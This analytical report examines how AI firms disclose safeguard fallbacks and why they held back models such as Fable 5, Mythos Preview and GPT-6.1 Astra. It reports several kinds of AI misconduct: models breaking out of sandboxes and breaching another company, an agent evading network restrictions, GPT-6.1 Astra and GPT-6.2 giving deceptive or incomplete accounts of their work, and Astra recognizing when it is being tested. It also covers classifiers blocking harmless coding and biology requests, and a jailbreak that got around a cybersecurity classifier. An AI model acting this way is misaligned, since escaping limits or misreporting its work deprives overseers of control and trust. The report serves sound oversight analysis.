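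The argument about probing is a reason not to tell the user that a safeguard was triggered, but it isn't a reason to leave the trigger out of an internal log, where an auditor could later count the interventions and look for mistaken ones. Even a perfect internal log would not have helped the researcher who received the failed answer, though. Anthropic's public statements about the hidden version deal with what users could see and don't establish what the company recorded.

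The replacement falls between concealment and a full explanation because it gives only the policy area. An attacker still learns whether each attempt got through, which is the risk Anthropic had wanted to avoid, but not how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

The disclosed category also doesn't show why a request was refused. The system card cites the company's terms and the danger of speeding up developers who lack adequate safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that another reason was to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips. Any of these three reasons could explain a refusal labeled `frontier_llm`, so even an official who reads the codes can't tell safety reasons from commercial ones.

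### What the trigger rates count

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure comes from early data and counts sessions with at least one visible fallback. The 0.03% figure is an estimate of something different, the share of all traffic that the hidden safeguard would affect.

The fallback rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by session or by request. If there are 100 sessions of 50 requests each, and four sessions contain one fallback each, the rate is 4% by session and 0.08% by request.

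A low average rate can also hide a serious obstacle for a small group of customers. Anthropic expected the hidden interventions to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations made up 0.1% of customers, sent an average amount of traffic and received all the interventions, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers (0.03% divided by 0.1%). That percentage would have been lower if they sent more traffic than average.

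Anthropic's announcement added that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On launch day this could not have been true of every such session, because a session in which the hidden safeguard weakened an answer had no fallback and would have counted among the unaffected ones.

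Testers found much higher rates than 5% because their questions are harder and more technical than everyday use. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several results:

| Rate | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with a visible fallback | Anthropic |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by the hidden safeguard (estimate) | Anthropic |
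| About 8% | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | Artificial Analysis |
| 20.9% | Attempts at coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic |
| About 35% | Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | The test's own evaluators |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI |

Vals AI also published its scores in two ways. When Opus 4.8 was allowed to answer the questions Fable 5 declined, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Both methods are defensible, but a reader who saw only the lower science score might conclude that Fable 5 knew little science.

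The evaluators had to work to separate the two models' answers because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch between models as a separate event in its log and not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. The gap doesn't measure the harm done by switching, because the flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with.

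### False positives and recalibration

Users soon reported switches that seemed pointless. Software developer Addy Osmani lost access to Fable 5 while working on a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed especially affected, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project could lead to a block or a fallback. Both are ordinary programming terms, and `unsafe` is a keyword in Rust.

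These reports are good evidence that harmless work triggered the safeguards, but weaker evidence about the cause. Anthropic's classifiers are AI systems that judge a request as a whole, so a project containing the word "unsafe" may have been flagged for something else, such as memory operations that resemble an attack. To show that the word was the cause, a developer would have to change only that word and send both versions several times.

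Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses "false positive" in two senses. It first defines the term as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, but later applies it to low-risk requests that the company chose to block as part of its safety margin. The first is a mistake that engineers should fix by retraining the classifier, while the second is intended and raises the question of whether the margin should be so wide. A log that marked both as "false positive" would not show which problem needs attention.

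Anthropic then moved the limits several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with almost all biology requests blocked | Fallbacks on everyday health questions |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the old one | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding requests |
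| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| September 1 | Further announcement, alongside Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions; roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users |

The last row comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Its 85% figure may repeat the August result or describe a second reduction. A second reduction of the same size would leave only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks (0.15 × 0.15). It is more likely a repeat of the August result, since the number is the same.

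These percentages don't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistaken. A classifier that fires 85% less often might be letting through more harmless requests, more dangerous ones or both. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists benefited much less than people asking about their lab results.

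The changes also affect how to read old records. If a biology question fell back in June and another was answered by Fable 5 in September, the two questions may have been identical. The name of the model that answered can now also help show why a request was flagged. In June, Opus 4.8 handled both cybersecurity and biology flags. Most Claude applications now send cybersecurity flags to Opus 4.8 and biology flags to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the current version.

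### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had already faced similar complaints. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Late that month, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

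Disclosing a model switch on request helps only users who already suspect one, and it identifies the model but not the reason for the switch. OpenAI intended its second model to handle distress better, whereas Anthropic's switch was meant to withhold an ability. A record that labeled both switches "safety fallback" would not show whether the company was trying to support the user or restrain them.

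In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. Requests that its systems flagged as risky went to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that legitimate requests could also be flagged, and said that request logs would show which model had responded. A notice appeared first in the command-line version of Codex, with other versions to follow.

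| Episode | What changed hands | What the user could learn | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sensitive messages, to a model meant to handle them better | The model's name, on asking | In October, OpenAI sent such messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant; disclosure stayed on request |
| Codex, February 2026 | Requests flagged for cybersecurity, to GPT-5.2 | The model's name in logs | A notice in the product, and a way to apply for verified access |
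| Fable 5, June 2026 | Nothing at first; later, frontier AI requests, to Opus 4.8 | Only a general warning in the system card | A notice, and a reason for developers |

Codex notified users that their account had been flagged and that their request had therefore gone to GPT-5.2. This notice was more informative than a bare model name, but a developer couldn't tell from it whether the current request was suspicious or an earlier one was. All three episodes ended with more disclosure or a new destination for the requests, and in at least the Anthropic case, users complained before the change. Companies may have made other hidden adjustments that nobody noticed, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

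### Mandated reasons in the EU's moderation database

A legal duty to give reasons produces far more evidence than complaints do. The largest collection is the European Commission's public database of the statements of reasons that platforms file under the Digital Services Act. Platforms select from fixed categories and write short texts, and researchers can download the statements.

*Automated Transparency* (2024), by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, examines how informative the entries are, using a legal analysis of the database's design and a sample of 131 million entries from November 2023. It finds some gain in transparency but considers compliance problematic, because the form gives platforms wide discretion over what they reveal. Platforms overwhelmingly cited their own terms of service, and seldom illegality, as the reason for their decisions.

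That preference is easy to misread because a post that violates a platform's rules, such as a threat, can also be illegal. Citing the rules lets the platform avoid interpreting the criminal law of an EU country. The entry is true, but a researcher who counted such entries as lawful speech would be wrong about an unknown number of them. As with other overdetermined denials, more than one ground applies, and the platform can choose the one that is easiest to defend.

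In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci tested the consistency of all 353.12 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms' grounds, restrictions, delays and use of automation, then checked the entries against the transparency reports the companies publish separately.

The platforms followed the database's structure only in part, and the structure did not fully suit what they had to report. A notable share of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. X reported no automated moderation in its database entries but described automated enforcement in its transparency report. Either at least one of these accounts was incomplete or X used the word "automated" differently in the two.

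An outsider could discover this only because X had described the same activity twice, and most fields have no second source. If a platform files "violates terms of service" for a removed post, nobody can check from the entry whether the post broke the rule, because the database does not contain the post. Both studies cover the last months of 2023, when the system was new, and the Commission has since revised the form. Their results may not describe current entries, but they are a warning about compulsory reason codes for AI systems. A company must enter something in a mandatory field, but it can choose the broadest label available.

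### What outsiders can infer about a trigger

An outsider can learn a lot about a visible safeguard. If the company correctly reports the name of the answering model, the outsider knows which model produced the text. Repeated tests can measure how often a certain kind of request falls back to a second model, and pairs of requests that differ in one word can show whether that word affects the fallback. Each test needs a new conversation, because after a fallback Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation to the second model without checking them.

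Such tests do not reveal the rule inside the classifier, because two different rules can give the same result on every request a tester tries. A system can also have several stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. A user whose request goes through can't tell whether the probe didn't flag it or the second check cleared it.

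Hidden safeguards are much harder to study, since the only sign is worse performance. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 70% of a set of tasks. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), a tester needs about 40 attempts with the safeguard and 40 without it to detect a fall to 40%. Detecting a fall to 65% takes about 1,370 of each. A tester without a large budget could therefore fail to notice that a company had slightly weakened its model's answers.

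A large budget doesn't let a tester run the model without the safeguard. The tester can compare answers to questions about training AI models with answers to questions about other software, but one set of questions may be harder. Comparing this month's answers with last month's doesn't work if the company has updated the model in between. A clean comparison requires running the same model on the same questions with the safeguard on and off. For the first version of Fable 5, only Anthropic, or someone it gave that access, could have done this.

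## Cases in which a company or government held back a model

An outsider can test a classifier by sending it requests but can't rerun a company's decision to hold back a whole model, so the main evidence is usually a statement by whoever made the decision. In each of the five cases below, people lost access to something and somebody named a constraint as the reason, though the constraint did not always require removing that access.

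### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public in May 2025 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). New classifiers blocked a narrow class of answers that would help with long, multi-step work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were not meant to block single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. According to Anthropic's summary of the safeguards, some users could use models without these classifiers. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

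In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It called the decision proactive and noted that its scaling policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But it also acknowledged that the policy required the higher standard for any model the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so by its own account the protections were mandatory for Opus 4.

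The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were both a precaution and a policy requirement. Anthropic chose to prepare them early, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this work began although the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The company could also have postponed the release until it had finished its tests. Once it decided to release Opus 4 without having ruled out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, its policy required the safeguards. The accurate entry is therefore "crossing not ruled out", since "voluntary precaution" would omit the policy requirement.

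A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The only practical difference was that Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections later.

An outsider could compare the announcement with the policy and send requests to see what the classifiers blocked, but could not inspect the security controls. Anthropic also mentioned that it could test and refine the protections before it needed them, a benefit unrelated to Opus 4's abilities.

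### Claude Mythos Preview: a limit the policy did not require

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public. It gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company wanted defenders to have this ability before attackers did.

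In a footnote to the card, Anthropic stated that its decision to hold back the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company's risk assessment is consistent with this. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

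The footnote may be evidence that the policy failed, because it would have permitted a release that Anthropic itself thought unwise. Another reading is that the policy covers only some dangers and that Anthropic used ordinary judgment to deal with this one. The first reading is more worrying for anyone relying on written policies, since a less cautious company could have released the model under the same policy.

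A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. Large models are expensive to run, and a company without enough chips to serve everyone has a reason to limit access and might prefer to cite safety in public. Anthropic's overview of the release decision does not mention capacity, but the company wrote that the decision was "largely" due to the model's cybersecurity abilities, which allows for other reasons.

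The terms of access are some evidence that a shortage of computing power was not the main reason. A shortage would explain why there were few customers, but not why they could use the model only for cybersecurity. In its next release, in June, Anthropic made Fable 5 available for general use but offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Both versions presumably cost about the same to run, so the limit on Mythos 5 is hard to attribute to capacity. But Anthropic may have gained computing power between April and June, so a shortage could still have contributed to the April decision. An outsider would need the company's capacity forecasts from that spring to find out how much.

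Outside groups, including government organizations, tested Mythos Preview and could confirm its capabilities. Anthropic also published a redacted assessment of the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic said some external reviewers would receive the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. None of this work was designed to establish why Anthropic limited access to the model.

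### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a block wider than its rule

In June 2026 the constraint came from the US government. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for everyone.

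Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed the order, so the public knew its wording mainly from Anthropic. The company described an instruction to suspend all access by foreign nationals, while Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes a requirement to obtain US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. Both descriptions can be correct if the order prohibited access until the government approved it. In a decision record, however, "access prohibited" and "approval missing" are different reasons, because a company can apply for a missing approval.

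Bloomberg Government also reports that the order applied laws on transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model, which was unprecedented and raised legal questions. An entry citing only "export control law" would therefore present a disputed interpretation as settled.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* describes the company as having gone "a step further". Anthropic said it had to cut them off to comply, which is plausible. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States, and a company account or billing address does not show the user's nationality. Anthropic could hardly have checked every user's citizenship in one evening. It might have checked them sooner for Mythos 5, which had only a small number of partners, but outsiders don't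 know whether it considered a narrower block.

The government's reason is even less certain. Anthropic believed officials had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguard against using Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it introduced a new cybersecurity classifier, which fits this account.

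But a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards in that version, so its users had no need to get around them. Officials may have worried about the underlying model or included both versions as a precaution. The letter or the department's files might show the reason.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

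On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

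The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations received the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later.

In this case, a published threshold did require action. OpenAI wrote that the designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but the designation did not specify how long to delay release or which customers to permit. OpenAI held the release until it judged the safeguards sufficient, and one of the measures it chose was to reserve the advanced tools for testers. An entry that read "cyber tools restricted: Critical threshold" would wrongly suggest that the threshold itself dictated that measure.

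The threshold was one of at least two reasons for the slowdown. During testing that summer, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, to the aftermath of this incident. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted one of them on August 28. In its August 18 post, OpenAI said that the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating had both made stronger safeguards more urgent. If either alone would have been enough for the company to slow down, the slowdown was overdetermined.

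OpenAI published part of its evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. One route to a Critical rating requires such attacks to work against "many" critical systems, at every level of severity. The published examples make the finding credible, but they are too few for an outsider to confirm that Astra meets that requirement.

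OpenAI's own tests alone would have given too favorable a picture of how reliably GPT-6.1 Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI had set traps that gave its models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. The tests were different, so both results can be correct.

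Transformer, a publication about AI, points to another difficulty in the system card, which is that Astra is unusually good at recognizing when someone is testing it. Its good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and OpenAI relied partly on such tests to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a bar without a published threshold

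On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for how it reports its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

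Jain described a trade-off in making models more persistent. Users want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" about this than earlier models. But a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also get past limits the user wanted it to respect.

The statement mentions no published threshold. None of the three areas in OpenAI's framework directly measures honesty or respect for a user's limits, but the framework could still have mattered indirectly. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it wrote that the safeguards had to prevent unauthorized actions by the model as well as misuse by people. The versions before and after GPT-6.1 Astra were both rated Critical, so it probably belonged at that level too. If so, a tendency to exceed its authority could have meant that its safeguards were inadequate, in which case the framework would have required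 OpenAI to wait.

Jain did not make that argument, so it is better supported to record the decision as a judgment made outside any published threshold. Others soon gave different reasons. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, praised OpenAI for withholding a model that had not met "its safety threshold". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) later reported that the purpose was to establish stronger safeguards. A database compiled from news reports could therefore list faults in the model, a missed threshold and missing safeguards as three separate reasons for the same decision.

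OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could be confused with its response to another event. On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and much other work with its most capable models. According to Mint, the company said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it was not the stated reason for shelving the model.

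OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model and a smaller one released with it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". One of the two faults Jain had named in September also concerned how a model reports its work.

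This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse at reporting, or its failure to stay within scope may have been decisive. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests, and the score OpenAI required, to tell. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause of that problem.

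### The five cases compared

| Case | What people lost | Stated ground | Did it require the step? | Other possible reasons | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Some answers related to weapons | Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below a threshold | Yes, for a release at that time | Practice with new safeguards | The policy text and what the classifiers block |
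| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | Cybersecurity abilities | No published rule did, according to Anthropic | Scarce computing power | The model's abilities, through outside testers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access | Government order on foreign nationals | For foreign nationals, yes; for Americans, only indirectly | Unknown concerns about the underlying model | That the letter exists, but not its text |
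| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Some internal work, an earlier release and open access to advanced cyber tools | Possible, then confirmed, Critical rating | It required safeguards, whose form OpenAI chose | The Hugging Face incident | Published test results and outside evaluations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole release | Scope and reporting | OpenAI named no threshold | Public scrutiny after other incidents | Jain's statement and the later release of GPT-6.2 Astra |

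The companies behind Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra acted because of thresholds they had already published, so people could compare each company's conduct with its own text. But the thresholds required safeguards, and both models were released to the public. A useful record would have one field for what the threshold required and another for the measures the company chose.

The companies based their most restrictive decisions on judgments outside any threshold they had named. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Five well-known cases are too few to show that this is typical, but they do show that counting threshold crossings would miss some of the most important decisions to hold back a model. Such judgments also do little to bind a company, which could release a similar model next year without breaking any published commitment.

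The restriction that followed the June order was broader than the order required because Anthropic had no quick way to identify foreign nationals. A record should list both the order and this limitation as reasons, since they have different remedies. Officials could narrow the order, or Anthropic could build a way to check nationality.

A threshold can also affect work outside its subject. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The Critical rating could therefore interrupt a user's long accounting task, even if the user had asked for nothing the rating was meant to prevent.

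### Stated reasons and motives

A company's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive if the company would probably have given the same reason whatever its motive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies that hold back a model mainly for safety cite safety 95% of the time, and companies that do so mainly for commercial reasons cite it 80% of the time. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, a statement that cites safety raises the probability of a safety motive only from 50% to about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). This doesn't require anyone to lie, because a company with a mainly commercial motive may also have real safety concerns.

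Some statements are better evidence because they are inconvenient for whoever makes them. Anthropic could have gained credit for its scaling policy by letting readers believe that the policy had stopped the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave up that credit in the footnote, which is therefore good evidence that the policy was not the reason. The footnote is much weaker evidence that cybersecurity was the whole reason.

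OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, where a new model would have been useful, so a purely promotional motive is less likely. But releasing a flawed model could have hurt the company more than shelving it, especially after a summer of security incidents, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was concerned about the public or its own reputation.

A collection of public announcements probably makes safety look like a more common reason for holding back a model than it is. Companies announce some of the models they hold back, but may quietly abandon others because they are expensive or disappointing.

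### What an outside audit could add

Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that outsiders need a way to determine how the company reaches such decisions, and that they should not depend on a voluntary process. An auditor with access to internal records could answer several questions that the public statements leave open:

- **Claude Mythos Preview:** Did Anthropic have enough computing power for a general release in April, and did anyone cite a shortage when the company decided?
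- **The June order:** What did the letter require, and which narrower ways of complying did Anthropic consider?
- **GPT-6 Astra:** Which delays did OpenAI order because of the possible Critical rating, and which because of the Hugging Face incident?
- **GPT-6.1 Astra:** What score did OpenAI require for scope and reporting, when did it set that score, and did GPT-6.2 Astra reach it?

Dates would be especially useful. OpenAI's bar could have determined the decision if the company set it before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, but a bar written down only afterwards might describe a decision already made.

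An auditor could also rerun the tests. This is worth doing even when a company reports its own results honestly, because a different test can reveal a different weakness, as the contrast between OpenAI's results and UK AISI's shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by two outside evaluators, UK AISI and Apollo Research. But such evaluations cover the model's behavior, and an evaluator may learn nothing about the meeting where executives decided to release it.

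That meeting's records would still not reveal every motive, because people can leave commercial considerations out of the minutes, particularly if they expect an auditor to read them. A better test would compare many decisions by the same company. If similar test results led to a delay when a delay would do the company little commercial harm, and to a release when a competitor was about to launch, the auditor would have evidence that competition influenced the decisions, whatever reason the company recorded. The auditor would need records of the models the company released despite warnings, as well as those it held back.
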